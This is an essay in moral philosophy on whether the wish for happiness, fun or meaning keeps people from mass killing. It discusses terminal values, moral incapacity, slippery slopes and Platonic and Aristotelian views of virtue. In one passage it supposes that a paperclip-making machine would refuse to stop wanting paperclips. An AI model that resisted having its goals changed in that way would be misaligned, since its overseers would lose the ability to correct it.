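# Whether happiness, fun and meaning keep people from catastrophic acts

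## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Many people think there are things they could never come to want, however much they change. For example, a woman might say that she could never want to kill millions of people. She grants that her tastes will change and that her politics may too, but she thinks she will go on wanting fun, happiness and a meaningful life, and that those wants will keep the others within bounds. A critic asks what she would want after a year with people trying to brainwash her, or after an injury that destroyed part of her brain. They may both be right, because she is talking about what follows from the aims she has, while he is talking about how she could lose them. Both also rely on words, especially "happiness", that philosophers use in several senses.

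### Wanting something for its own sake

A person wants an instrumental value because it leads to something else, and a terminal value for its own sake. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a man whose sister has pneumonia. The man wants to give her penicillin only because he expects it to cure her. If he came to believe it would kill her, he would fight just as hard to keep it from her. His wish for her to live does not depend on any further result.

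Yudkowsky then gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much the brother wants it, which is 1 if his sister lives and 0 if she dies. An action's expected utility is the average of these utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is if he takes that action. With penicillin she has a 0.9 chance of living, so giving it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Without it, her chance of living is 0.3, and so is the expected utility. The utilities represent the brother's terminal values. The value of penicillin comes entirely from the probabilities, so it changes with his beliefs about medicine. Two people with identical terminal values can therefore do opposite things because they have different beliefs about the world.

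Everyday motives can form the same kind of chain. A man rides roller-coasters because they are fun, and he wants fun, perhaps, because it makes him happy from one moment to the next. If he gives up roller-coasters for chess, his ultimate goal is still happiness. The woman thinks her own motives work this way. She believes she could only want something that served happiness, and she cannot see how killing millions would.

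One objection is that the chain has a single end only because one word covers so many goods. The taste of chocolate, a won game, a finished piece of work and a sudden insight are very different experiences, and calling them all "happiness" doesn't show what they share. Some wants do not seem to end in an experience. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, Yudkowsky recalls telling the futurist Greg Stock that he would never take a pill that simulated the joy of scientific discovery, even if the pill were more fun than the science. His refusal makes sense if he wants the discovery as well as the joy. A defender of the chain could reply that he refuses in order to avoid the distress he feels at the thought of living on pills, but this reply is weak because a good enough pill would remove that distress too. If the objection holds, the woman has several terminal values instead of a single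 anchor. These values can conflict, and she could lose them one at a time.

### Happiness, fun, eudaimonia and meaning

Philosophers who write about happiness usually mean either a state of mind or a life that goes well for the person living it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011). In this report the word means the state of mind, unless a writer clearly means more by it. Philosophers disagree about what that state is. Hedonists identify it with a balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Life-satisfaction theorists identify it with a favourable attitude to one's life as a whole, so an artist who suffers constantly but wholeheartedly affirms her life counts as happy. Others identify it with a good overall emotional condition, roughly the opposite of depression or anxiety, and on their account the artist may well not be happy.

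Fun is narrower than happiness. Drawing on interviews, experiments and photographs of people's experiences, Oh and Pham (2022), in *A Liberating-Engagement Theory of Consumer Fun*, trace fun to enjoyable engagement and a sense of liberation. Pham, in *The Psychology of Consumer Fun*, describes it as a temporary release from psychological restriction through an enjoyable activity. Fun can come and go without much effect on happiness. Someone in deep distress might fill her days with fun and still break down in tears whenever the house goes quiet, and only a hedonist would call her happy. Haybron (2001), in *Happiness and pleasure*, rejects the hedonist view, arguing that many pleasures are not plausibly part of happiness.

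Eudaimonia is the Greek term for a life that goes well as a whole. Aristotle's followers think such a life consists of virtuous activity or, more broadly, of fulfilling human capacities. The standard example of how it differs from happiness is the contented couch potato, who is happy because he enjoys his life and has what he wants, but who is not doing well, according to Aristotelians, because he does nothing with his abilities. The Stanford entry also discusses Genghis Khan, whose case is closer to the subject of this report. Whether he had a happy life, in the sense of one that went well for him, depends on whether one thinks that getting what one wants is enough or that a life of evildoing is a poor one however successful.

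Meaning is what makes a life significant or worthwhile. A person may feel that her life has meaning when others would judge that it doesn't, or the reverse. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020) lists love, knowledge and creativity as typical examples. Philosophers usually distinguish meaning from happiness with Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences she likes. A life inside it could be very happy, but few philosophers would call it meaningful, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007). Meaning also differs from how well a life goes for the person living it. The reception of Van Gogh's paintings after his death seems to have added to the meaning of his life, when nothing could any longer go well or badly for him. Virtue isn't the only source of meaning either, since a scientific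 discovery or excellence as a dancer can add it.

How much the woman has to argue for depends on which of these definitions she uses. If she means eudaimonia, and counts virtue as part of it, then a mass killer fails to achieve her aim almost by definition, though it is then less obvious that most people have that aim. If she means pleasure, satisfaction or fun, the definition doesn't include other people's welfare, so she needs evidence about what killing does to the killer. Meaning falls in between. Someone may argue that an immoral life is meaningless, but they have to defend that claim, because it doesn't follow from the definition of "meaning" alone.

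### Whose happiness

Someone who says "I want happiness" may want her own happiness or everyone's. Suppose her own happiness is the only thing she wants for its own sake. The deaths of millions would then matter to her only because of their effects on her, such as guilt, the loss of friends, and the risk of prison or of dying in the disaster herself. A defender of the claim has to show that, for her, these harms would always outweigh whatever she stood to gain, or that a life that includes such an act cannot go well, however she feels about it.

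A woman who wants everyone's happiness has a much more direct reason to refuse, because every death counts against the act, including the deaths she would never hear about. But her aim also counts the happiness that survivors or later generations might gain, so her defender has to show that no such gain, real or merely believed in, could outweigh the victims' lost happiness. Proof that killers suffer terrible remorse would add little to this defence, since her own remorse is one person's unhappiness among millions. Most people presumably want some of each and care far more about their own families than about strangers, so for them both defences have to work.

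Some philosophers deny that anyone terminally wants the happiness of others. On their view, a mother helps her son because believing that he is well makes her happy. Yudkowsky answers with the example of a mother who pushes her son out of the path of a truck and dies, which will not make her happy. The egoist can reply that she still did it because the decision felt important to her. Yudkowsky responds that this confuses the two quantities in the arithmetic above, expected utility, which ranks actions, and utility, which ranks outcomes. The feeling that a decision is important belongs with expected utility, but the dispute was about utility. The mother has to imagine her son alive in order to choose, but she is aiming for a future in which he is alive, and she would not settle for one in which she merely believed it. The argument seems sound as far as it goes. It removes a reason for thinking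 that everyone must be selfish underneath, but it leaves open how far anyone's concern reaches, since a mother who would die for her son may care very little about a distant city.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, describes a man who has this narrow kind of concern but is harmless. Life is going well for him, and when he sees others in hardship, he decides that it is no business of his and that he will not take from them, envy them or help them. Kant thinks that humanity could survive if everyone lived like this, although no one could consistently will it, because each person will sometimes need help. The man is safe to live beside because he has resolved to take nothing from anyone, and this resolve is separate from his wish to be happy. Kant thinks that every human being wants their own happiness by natural necessity, but *The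 Metaphysical Elements of Ethics* lists the happiness of others among the ends that people have a duty to adopt. If he is right, everyone can be relied on to seek their own happiness, but that aim protects other people less directly than seeking the happiness of others does.

### Three strengths of "never"

The woman's "never" could carry any of three claims, and her critic's examples bear on them very differently.

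| Claim | What she asserts | Could brainwashing refute it? | Could brain damage refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-aims | With the aims I have now, I would not commit a catastrophic act. | No | No |
| Argument-proof | No argument or new information could bring me to commit one. | Only so far as arguments or false information do the work | No |
| Unconditional | Nothing at all, including damage to my brain, could bring me to commit one. | Yes | Yes |

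A catastrophic act here is a deliberate act that kills very many people or ruins their lives. To refute the present-aims claim, the critic would have to show that her present aims permit or even recommend such an act in some situation she might face. Cases in which she loses those aims don't refute the claim.

The argument-proof claim is much bolder than it looks, because it covers her beliefs as well as her aims. If someone gives the brother in the penicillin example false information about the drug, he will withhold the cure out of love for his sister. Similarly, a woman who wants people to live could do something terrible if someone convinced her that it would save many more. So she cannot infer "no information could bring me to do it" from "my terminal values will not change". Brainwashing here means changing beliefs or loyalties by coercion, isolation and pressure instead of by reasons,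 and a case that works purely in that way does not count against the claim. Real captors also lie, preach and control the news, and a case does count if their lies caused the change. A change caused by a tumour or a blow to the head never counts, because it involves no reasons.

Only the unconditional claim is vulnerable to both of the critic's examples. In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, an essay on whether an artificial mind would reason its way to better goals, Eli Tyre illustrates the difference with an imaginary pill that permanently removes a person's empathy. Tyre expects that most people would be horrified to be offered it. They would judge the change by the goals they already have, and refuse. But refusing protects only people who are given the choice. A stroke can change someone without their consent, and a captor could hide the pill in their food.

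Value drift, a change in a person's terminal values over time, need not make that person more inclined to kill. An injured woman who stops caring about anything has lost what was supposed to keep her from catastrophic acts, but she may also be less likely than before to carry out any large plan, good or bad. To refute the unconditional claim, the critic needs to show both that people's personalities change and that the injury or the captivity could credibly lead to a catastrophic act.

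### Kant's doubt about happiness as a guide

None of this affects the present-aims claim, which is probably what most people mean when they talk as the woman does. But that claim needs an aim definite enough to rule out some acts, and Kant doubted that happiness is definite enough.

Kant grants that everyone wants to be happy and that this is part of being human, so the woman can expect the aim to outlast her tastes and her politics. But he argues that nobody can say consistently what happiness consists in. People learn what makes them happy only from experience, piece by piece, whereas the idea of happiness is of a whole, the greatest possible well-being now and in every future condition. Wealth may bring worry and envy. Insight may only make a person more aware of evils she cannot escape, or give her new needs. A long life could be a long misery, and even good health can lead someone into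 excesses that a weaker body would have prevented. The woman would have to be omniscient to choose correctly. Kant concludes that happiness is "an ideal not of reason but of imagination", and that it can yield counsels (diet, frugality, politeness, restraint) that work on average, but no commands.

Later work on life satisfaction gives him some support. According to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may form judgments of their lives on the spot, and the weather or finding a coin may sway them, though the significance of this research is still disputed. Better measurement would not solve another problem, which is that a person's values often don't determine how good a life has to be to be good enough. One woman can reasonably be content with having very little of what she wants, while another is dissatisfied with having most of it.

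This is awkward for the anchor, because the aim's permanence seems tied to its vagueness. The wish to be happy can survive almost any change in a person partly because almost anything she came to want could count as part of happiness. In any case, Kant did not rely on happiness to restrain people. The same book, in an older translation, opens with the warning that happiness inspires pride, and often presumption, in anyone who lacks a good will to correct its influence (Kant, in *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*).

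His argument is limited, though, because he was asking whether the wish for happiness could ever command an action without exception. A person can be quite unsure what would make her happy and still be fairly sure that some things would not. He himself lists restraint among the counsels that usually promote happiness. So the indeterminacy of happiness is a reason not to use it as a guarantee, but it is a much weaker objection to the more modest idea that people who want to be happy will usually find mass killing a very poor way to become so.

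## The case that deeper aims keep a person's values steady

The woman who says she could never want to kill millions has an argument for expecting her deeper aims to last. It starts from how people change their goals and doesn't depend on how she defines happiness.

### How an argument changes a goal

In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, Eli Tyre describes a college student who is having second thoughts about his plan to become a doctor. The student may ask whether he would be happier as a philosopher, a programmer or a hermit in the wilderness. He may hear that he could save more lives by working in finance and giving a tenth of his salary to fight malaria, and try to check whether it's true. He may notice that he has been assuming his parents will only love him if he becomes a doctor like his father, and decide that he doesn't want to live on those terms. Or he may look up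 what doctors earn. Any of these could turn him away from medicine, and each appeals to something else he wants.

Suppose someone now tells the student to spend his life painting things orange, because the world would then contain many more orange things. The reasoning is correct, but it doesn't persuade him because he doesn't care how many orange things there are. Tyre concludes that people judge a goal only by other goals they hold, and that an argument can move someone only if it appeals to something they already want.

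The student can ask the same question about the goals he has been using as standards. If he is choosing by salary, he can ask why money matters to him, and his answer will be something like security or freedom from worry. In another of Tyre's examples, Bob urges Alice to buy a Prius instead of a Hummer for the sake of future generations, and Alice says that she doesn't care about future generations. To argue that she should, Bob has to appeal to something else in her, such as a sense of fairness or a dislike of suffering. The principle also applies to people who don't calculate consequences. Someone who asks whether it would be virtuous to be honest at all times is judging honesty by a further aim, virtue.

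Asking why a person wants something leads either to terminal values or round in a circle, where the person wants X because of Y, Y because of Z, and Z because of X. Tyre suggests treating such a circle as a single terminal value, since nothing outside it supports it. He expects that as people criticize their own goals, they will drop the ones that conflict until the rest are compatible. One could then trace anyone's present goals back through earlier ones to the dispositions they were born with, which he says include empathy, curiosity, a sense of fairness and a dislike of pain.

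If this is right, the woman could change her mind about taxes, religion and marriage without changing her terminal values, because she would only be changing her mind about what serves them. Similarly, a commenter in an online debate about morality had changed their social views many times, each time because some other arrangement seemed to serve their values better. The commenter said that someone who prizes freedom might oppose gun control even if looser laws led to some deaths, but hardly anyone would if convinced that those laws would kill 90 per cent of the world's population. The commenter couldn't see what would persuade them to prefer human suffering to human happiness. Even if someone proved that the goodness of suffering was part of the fabric of the universe, the commenter would still ask why they should care.

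The commenter did allow one large exception. Someone could persuade them to make people unhappy by showing that it served something they wanted even more. So under Tyre's principle, it is hard to argue a person into wanting suffering for its own sake, but much easier to argue them into causing it for another purpose. Tyre's list of inborn dispositions also includes competitiveness, tribal instincts and a wish to be well thought of by one's group. Someone calling for a massacre can appeal to those just as Bob appeals to Alice's sense of fairness.

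### Why people refuse to change their own aims

Tyre's principle also applies to changes people could make to themselves. The usual example is an imaginary Gandhi who wants nobody to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that will make him want to kill. The online article *preference stability* explains that he refuses because he expects that he would murder people if he took it, and he regards the extra deaths as bad. He would presumably be content with his new desires afterwards, but he chooses before taking the pill and judges the result by his current values.

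The same reasoning applies to goals other than pacifism. The article gives the example of an imaginary machine that wants only to make paperclips, which would refuse to stop wanting them because fewer paperclips would result. This reasoning assumes that Gandhi cares about what happens after he has changed, and that he knows what the pill does. The article grants that a less capable agent might not understand what would result from changing itself. People often don't either, since someone who takes a new job or makes new friends can rarely tell in advance what they will come to care about. Emergencies may also be an exception. If Gandhi knew that only a man willing to kill could prevent a much larger slaughter, his wish that people should live might itself be a reason to take the pill.

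Tyre generalises from Gandhi to the rule that agents will usually not change their own terminal goals. His evidence from people comes from a worksheet on attitudes to sexuality that he has handed out in workshops. He reports a clear pattern in which asexual people would not take a pill that increased their sex drive, because it would give them an inconvenient new need, while people with a high sex drive are vehemently opposed to losing it. This is weak evidence, because it is an informal impression and because, according to a footnote, the worksheet actually asked whether people would rather make everyone in the world asexual or everyone bisexual. Someone could answer that question by thinking about what would be good for other people rather than what they wanted for themselves. His guess that most people would refuse the empathy pill is more plausible, but he hasn't tested it.

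People set out to change some of their dispositions. Tyre thinks he could train himself out of anger, and that this might well be a good thing. That fits his principle, because he would be judging his anger by other things he values. A person who set out to get rid of the values he was using to judge everything else would not fit the principle.

*Taking Ourselves Seriously*, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005), gives a reason to think that people would resist slowly ceasing to care about something. It distinguishes caring about something from merely wanting it. A man may idly want to flick away a crumb and not mind if the wish disappeared. But when people care about something, they want to go on wanting it. They feel that they have lapsed if they neglect it, and if the desire begins to fade, they are inclined to try to revive it. A woman who cares about other people in this sense might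 go back to visiting her sick neighbour because she was ashamed of how little she had lately thought about him.

### What a person cannot bring themselves to do

Frankfurt thinks that some refusals, unlike turning down a pill, don't depend on a decision. He begins with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's remark that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Frankfurt agrees that the man makes no mistake in logic, but thinks we would call him crazy and mean it literally. He locates the defect in the man's will rather than his reasoning, because the man is prepared to make a choice that we could not bring ourselves to make under any circumstances.

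Frankfurt calls such a choice unthinkable, meaning that a rational person can imagine it but can't treat it as a real option. If a man carefully weighed the world against his finger and chose the world, his need to think about it would still show that something was wrong with him.

This gives the woman some protection that Tyre's argument does not. On Tyre's account, someone could move her to kill by convincing her that it would save many more people, because she wants to save people. Frankfurt points out that a person may believe an act is appropriate, or even required, and still be unable to go through with it when the moment comes. If killing is unthinkable for the woman in this sense, she could accept the argument and still not kill anyone.

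Frankfurt does not think that this inability comes from seeing that some things are important in themselves. He argues that a thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so any judgment of importance depends on another, and the series has to end in something that somebody cares about. A person who set aside all their concerns could not begin to work out what to care about. Frankfurt therefore agrees with Tyre that people can judge aims only from within the aims they already have. He adds that people do not control many of these aims. Nobody can start or stop loving something just by deciding to, and sometimes nothing they try has any effect.

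But the aims that Frankfurt thinks nearly everyone shares are mostly about oneself. He says people cannot help caring about staying alive and avoiding crippling injury, chronic suffering and endless boredom, and that they need at least some contact with others. Someone could care about all of these things and be indifferent to the deaths of strangers. What else people love varies, and he thinks it can be almost anything, including a group, a tradition or an ideal. People have especially strong reasons to serve what they love, and Frankfurt knows of no convincing argument that morality must always override other concerns. So a man who loves his nation might find in that love a reason to kill that he cannot help taking seriously. Hume's example doesn't rule this out, because it compares the destruction of the world with a scratched finger, and people who plan massacres seldom think their cause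 is trivial.

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called the same kind of inability "moral incapacity". In *Making Sense of Humanity* (1995) he connects it with character, so that we can learn what sort of person someone is from what they cannot do. In his view, being incapable of doing something, or even of thinking of it, may be a virtue, but it may also be a failing, such as a kind of feebleness.

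Williams distinguishes moral incapacity from merely psychological incapacity by its connection with deliberation. A man who is terrified of heights may decide to cross a bridge and then find that his legs won't carry him. A woman who considers betraying a friend and concludes "I can't" discovers her incapacity by thinking about what to do. The traditional example is Martin Luther's claim that he could do no other. *Moral incapacity and deliberation* (1999) raises three difficulties for the idea. Luther may have been able to do otherwise, two moral incapacities may conflict, and in some cases nobody seems to deliberate. The article answers the second difficulty by adding the condition "other things being equal", while maintaining that a real element of necessity remains. The condition matters for catastrophic acts because a man who can neither kill civilians nor abandon his own people may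 come to believe that he must do one or the other, and then his moral incapacities no longer settle what he will do.

Philosophers also disagree about whether these incapacities belong to the will, as Frankfurt holds, or to reason. *Knowledge of Moral Incapacity* (2023) argues that they belong to reason because this best explains how people know about them. The woman does seem to reflect on her commitments to know that she couldn't kill, rather than predict her own behaviour as she might a stranger's. But if her incapacity depends on her reasons, an argument that changed those reasons could presumably remove it, whereas on Frankfurt's view she might remain incapable even after the argument had convinced her.

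On either view, the inability may not last. Zimmerman (1995), in *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, imagines a compassionate woman, Connie, who sees a child bleeding and screaming for help in the street while other people walk past. Ignoring him is unthinkable to her. Even if this makes her unable to ignore him now, she may still be able to ignore such a child later, because she could start steeling herself against such appeals. Similarly, someone who cannot speak Swahili today can start taking lessons. Connie's compassion gives her a reason not to steel herself, but it could also give her a reason to do so if it made her want to be a surgeon, since surgeons have to get used to blood and screaming.

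### The values that the argument protects

None of these arguments depends on the person's values being good. Zimmerman remarks that Hitler presumably did not find his own actions unthinkable. Frankfurt's account of caring applies just as well to a man who cares about revenge and fears losing his resolve.

Tyre illustrates the point by suggesting that many high-functioning sociopaths would turn down a pill that cured them, just as most other people would turn down one that took away their empathy. He admits that this is speculation, and it rests on his vague memory of amusement in the memoir *Confessions of a Sociopath* at people who give up something real, like money, for something fake, like a sense of being important. His principle also doesn't quite imply the prediction. A sociopath who doesn't care about others would have no compassionate reason to want the cure, but he might want it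 because he was lonely or tired of being in trouble with the police.

A more extreme case comes from *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by Yudkowsky that Tyre retells. Humans meet an alien species that eats most of its own children while the children are conscious and screaming. The aliens evolved to punish any parent who tried to spare a child, and they built their ideas of honour, friendship and the good of the tribe on that practice. Their word for "good" means "to eat children". Tyre asks what moral argument a human could give them. By his own principle, the argument would have to appeal to something the aliens already want, but their deepest wants support eating children.

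The woman therefore can't treat the steadiness of her aims as evidence that they are harmless. She has to establish separately that they rule out mass killing before Tyre's argument gives her a reason to think they will continue to do so. The same steadiness may also work against her if her aims ever do change. A Gandhi who had swallowed the murder pill would refuse the antidote for the same reason he once refused the pill. So if captivity or a brain injury altered what she wanted, her own judgment might not lead her back to her old aims.

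### Losing an aim one per cent at a time

Gandhi's refusal is easy because the pill would change him completely. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines Gandhi giving up his pacifism in small steps. Gandhi would not become a murderer for $1 million, but suppose someone offers him $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and giving the money to charity might save some lives. He accepts, and then he gets the same offer again.

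The original Gandhi might be willing to go down to 95 per cent, if that is the lowest level at which he can be sure of remaining a pacifist. He therefore plans to take five pills, collect $5 million and stop. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill will have only 95 per cent of the original reluctance. He cares slightly less about pacifism, so 90 per cent looks acceptable to him. If each pill takes off one point, and each successive Gandhi is comfortable with losing five more, the process goes as follows.

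| Reluctance to kill when he makes his plan | Lowest level he is willing to reach | Pills taken by the time he reaches it | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 5 | $5 million |
| 95% | 90% | 10 | $10 million |
| 90% | 85% | 15 | $15 million |
| 50% | 45% | 55 | $55 million |
| 5% | 0% | 100 | $100 million |

The price of a pill stays the same, but the lowest level of reluctance Gandhi will accept is always five points below his current level, so it falls with each pill he takes. While he has more than 5 per cent of his reluctance left, he would refuse a single pill that took him straight to zero, yet he gets there by taking one pill after another.

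His deeper aims don't prevent this. He takes the first pill partly because he wants to save lives, which is the kind of terminal value that was supposed to hold him back. As long as he still wants to save lives, he also has a reason to take the next pill, because each payment could save more people.

If Gandhi foresaw the whole sequence, he would realise that he was being asked to become a murderer for $100 million, and he would refuse the first pill. Alexander finds this odd too, because Gandhi would be rejecting $1 million to avoid a change that might barely affect how he acts. Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a stopping point in advance and bind himself to it. This stopping point is the "Schelling fence" of the title. Alexander uses "Schelling point" to mean an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or he could give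 his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took a sixth.

Each device depends on a value that the pills don't change. The oath works only if Gandhi at 95 per cent still cares about keeping his word, and the threat to his possessions works only if he values them more than the money still on offer. This suggests that having several terminal values may be safer than having one. A person could lose them one at a time, but someone who is growing less reluctant to kill may still be honest or love her children, and may be able to use those values to hold herself to her earlier view of killing.

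The example also assumes that Gandhi has no fixed standard. If he had asked before every pill whether the original Gandhi would approve, he would have stopped at 95 per cent. People do sometimes go on applying an old standard after their feelings have changed, but they also lose track of it. Alexander compares the pills to playing the computer game *Civilization* late at night. He means to be in bed by midnight, but at midnight he allows himself ten more minutes, because the next ten minutes matter a great deal to him and a little lost sleep doesn't. He reasons the same way at ten past twelve, and he ends up playing until sunrise. The comparison is only partial, because his terminal values don't change during the night, but it shows that a series of small permissions can take someone far past a limit.

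### The reply that no aim is beyond criticism

Critical rationalists reject the idea that people have fixed fundamental aims. They follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism and that nobody can finally justify an idea. Tyre wrote his essay in reply to them because some of them argue that a truly intelligent machine would not stay attached to a harmful goal. In his summary, they apply the same view to people. They see a goal as an idea like any other, which creative minds criticise and tend to improve. People are born with tendencies such as a fear of heights, but they can overcome them, and some learn to find skydiving exhilarating.

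On this view, the woman is wrong to look for safety in deep aims that she could never give up, because they would prevent her from finding out if one of them was mistaken.

The physicist David Deutsch makes a related point with his "fun criterion", which he explains in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. By "fun" he means creating knowledge in a state where all of a person's kinds of knowledge are in harmony, rather than an emotion. These kinds include what people can state, what they know but can't state, and what they are not conscious of. Grammar is his example of the second kind, since people can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to give the rule. All these ideas contain some truth and some error, and he thinks it is always a mistake to shield any of them from criticism or replacement.

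Deutsch illustrates this with an exercise book that tells its reader to do a certain number of repetitions, however it feels. The book contains some knowledge, but so may the reader's sense that something is wrong. If she has already decided that the programme is good by definition and that her suffering doesn't count, she can't discover a better one. Under the fun criterion, she would treat "this isn't fun" as a criticism that she may have to answer, perhaps by changing the exercise or by stopping. She wouldn't have to avoid pain, because people can have fun while their muscles hurt. For similar reasons, Deutsch distrusts long-term goals that govern everything a person does in the meantime, since the person may die without finding out that the goal was wrong.

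So Deutsch and the woman both give fun a central place, but she relies on it to keep her other values from changing, while he sees it as a sign that she isn't forcing herself to keep any of them.

Tyre accepts much of this. He agrees that goals are ideas, expects people's goals to change, and says he would hate to see his present values locked in for ever. But he disagrees about where criticism leads. People criticise each goal using their other goals, so the goals they end up with depend on the ones they started with. Two minds that started with very different dispositions could reason equally well and settle on different values. The aliens who eat their children could be as open to criticism as anyone and still find that the practice survived every criticism that mattered to them.

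Tyre asks his readers for counterexamples to the principle that people judge goals only by other goals. One might be a man who grew up despising some group of people, spends a week working beside one of them and finds that he can't keep up his contempt. Nobody appealed to any of his goals. Tyre could reply that the man already had some empathy and the week brought it out, which is probably correct. But then almost anything in a person that could change their mind counts as a "goal". This makes the principle very hard to refute but also less reassuring, since everyone has many such dispositions and no one has examined them all.

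The critical rationalists seem to be right that people can revise aims that once felt ultimate, and Tyre seems to be right that they have to start from something already there. Neither view supports the claim that a person would never commit a catastrophic act under any conditions. Deutsch says in the interview that he would not call it impossible for humanity to destroy itself, because people can make wrong choices, and enough wrong choices could be fatal.

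### Avoiding horrible acts to avoid feeling horrible

Tyre's argument is about whatever a person wants for its own sake, and people can be wrong about what that is. In another online discussion, a commenter said that he would not at the time build a machine for killing babies, but only because he wanted to avoid feeling horrible. He didn't value refraining for its own sake. If he could turn off the parts of his brain that made him squeamish, and stood to gain something he valued, he would probably build it. He pointed out that other people had built doomsday devices, and he saw no reason to assume that he was so different from them.

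The critic drew the natural conclusion that such a man would operate the machine in exchange for enough stimulation of the right part of his brain. He doubted that people are like this, because he thought some moral values are inborn, but he gave the commenter credit for accepting what followed from his own position.

Some made-up numbers show how the commenter differs from Gandhi. Suppose that a terrible act would bring either man a benefit of 10, and that his horror at having done it would count as −100. Gandhi also counts the victims' deaths, at, say, −1,000. Both men refuse, because the commenter's total is 10 − 100 = −90 and Gandhi's is 10 − 100 − 1,000 = −1,090. Now suppose someone offers each of them a pill that removes the horror, and taking it counts as −1. The commenter's total becomes 10 − 1 = 9, so he takes the pill and commits the act. Gandhi still refuses, because the pill does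 nothing for the victims and his total with it would be 10 − 1 − 1,000 = −991.

Zimmerman describes a similar difference between Connie and a man whose severe agoraphobia keeps him from leaving his house. Both act on an impulse they may be unable to resist. The man typically does not identify with his impulse, whereas Connie wholeheartedly welcomes being unable to pass the child by. He would probably be glad of a cure for his fear, while she would probably be appalled by a cure for her compassion. The commenter's attitude to his own squeamishness is much more like the agoraphobic man's attitude to his fear.

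Most people are probably reluctant for a mixture of reasons. Zimmerman says he finds it unthinkable to torture his cat, partly out of moral concern, but he doubts that this is the main reason. His fondness for the cat and his disgust at the idea play a large part. He might not mind losing the disgust, at least if it bothered him in other situations. Fondness is different, because someone who is fond of a cat wants the cat to be all right, not just to avoid feeling bad.

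If the woman relies on her own happiness, understood as a state of mind, to keep her values steady, then the commenter's position is closer to hers than she would probably like. She may be right that killing would make her miserable, but if that is her only objection, she also has a reason to look for ways to avoid the misery. She might not need a pill for that, because she could leave the killing to other people and avoid finding out what happened to the victims.

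## The case that a happy life excludes great wrongdoing

Many philosophers, starting with Plato, have held that nobody can do great wrong and be happy, however cheerful they feel. Someone who objects to killing only because it would upset her assumes that she could kill and still be happy if she found a way not to mind. If these philosophers are right, she could not, and her wish to be happy gives her a reason not to kill even if a pill would stop her from minding.

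### Plato's challenge and his answer

Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, presents both sides of the argument. Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells the story of Gyges' ring, in which a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and seize the throne. Glaucon suggests that anybody with such a ring would do the same, and that people behave justly only because they couldn't get away with injustice.

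Glaucon then describes two men. One is completely unjust, but so clever that everyone thinks he is just, and he has money, friends and honours. The other is completely just, but everyone thinks he is unjust, and they flog, torture and finally kill him. Glaucon asks Socrates, the main speaker, to show that the just man is still happier.

Socrates answers that injustice is a disorder in the soul. He divides the soul into reason, spirit (the source of anger and pride) and appetite. In a just person each part does its own work, with reason in charge and spirit helping it control the appetites. In an unjust person the parts fight or appetite takes over, which Socrates compares to illness. Glaucon concludes, and Socrates agrees, that if life is hardly worth living with a ruined body, no amount of luxury can make it worth living with a ruined soul. Socrates' worst case is the tyrant, who can do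 whatever he likes but has cravings he can never satisfy, trusts nobody and lives in fear among flatterers. Socrates calculates, perhaps as a joke, that a good king's life is 729 times more pleasant than the tyrant's.

This account describes some killers better than others. A man who murders in a rage may well have a disordered soul, but someone else could plan the deaths of millions while living simply and keeping his temper. David Sachs made a similar objection in *A Fallacy in Plato's Republic* (1963). He argued that Plato defends having an orderly soul, when Glaucon had asked about ordinary justice, which means not killing, stealing or breaking promises. Plato could reply that someone truly ruled by reason also knows what is good and cares too little about wealth or power to kill for them. But by Plato's own account, very few people have that knowledge. Everyone else may look for happiness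 in the wrong place, as the tyrant does.

### Aristotle and the Stoics

Aristotle thought that when people want one thing for the sake of another, the series should end in eudaimonia. Moore (2020), in *Why Virtuous Activity Doesn’t Constitute Flourishing*, takes this to be a claim about what justifies an action, not about what everyone actually aims at. On this reading, Aristotle can tell the woman what she ought to want, but he can't assure her that she or anyone else wants it.

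Aristotle argued that eudaimonia consists mainly in exercising the virtues over a complete life. Having them isn't enough, since a man could be brave while asleep and get no benefit from it. He also thought happiness takes some luck, and that it was nonsense to call a good man happy while he was on the rack.

On this account a mass murderer can't be happy because he lacks justice, but this assumes that justice forbids his killings. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature, and in the *Politics* he calls it just to make war on them if they refuse to submit. Arpaly, in *It Ain't Necessarily So*, suspects that he wasn't talking about specifically moral virtue, since his ideal person's excellences include wit and the ability to give good parties. Moore points out that Aristotle thought the highest happiness lay in philosophical contemplation, and worries that an ethics built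 on this would treat most people as servants of an intellectual few. So someone could want eudaimonia as Aristotle understood it and still approve of a good deal of violence.

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, thought that virtue was enough for happiness. They considered it reasonable to prefer health, money and life to their opposites, but did not think any of these made people happier. A true Stoic would be very hard to bribe or threaten into taking part in a massacre, because he would believe that neither the bribe nor the threatened punishment could affect his happiness.

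The Stoic view would be a very strong safeguard against great wrongdoing, but few people can believe it. Arpaly considers a virtuous woman who suffers torture, poverty or the loss of those she loves, and says it would be insulting to tell her she was flourishing. The Stoics also thought that hardly anyone had ever become virtuous, so on their view nearly everyone who wants to be happy is failing, usually without understanding why. Even if their theory is true, it offers no reassurance about such people.

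### Foot's Letter-Writers

The British philosopher Philippa Foot defended a link between virtue and happiness in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She discusses the Letter-Writers, her name for a group of people who had opposed the Nazis and wrote to their families from prison while awaiting execution. They loved their families and longed to go home. Foot suggests that in one sense they sacrificed their happiness by refusing to go along with the Nazis, but that in another sense they didn't, because they couldn't have regarded the life they would have gained by giving in as a happy one.

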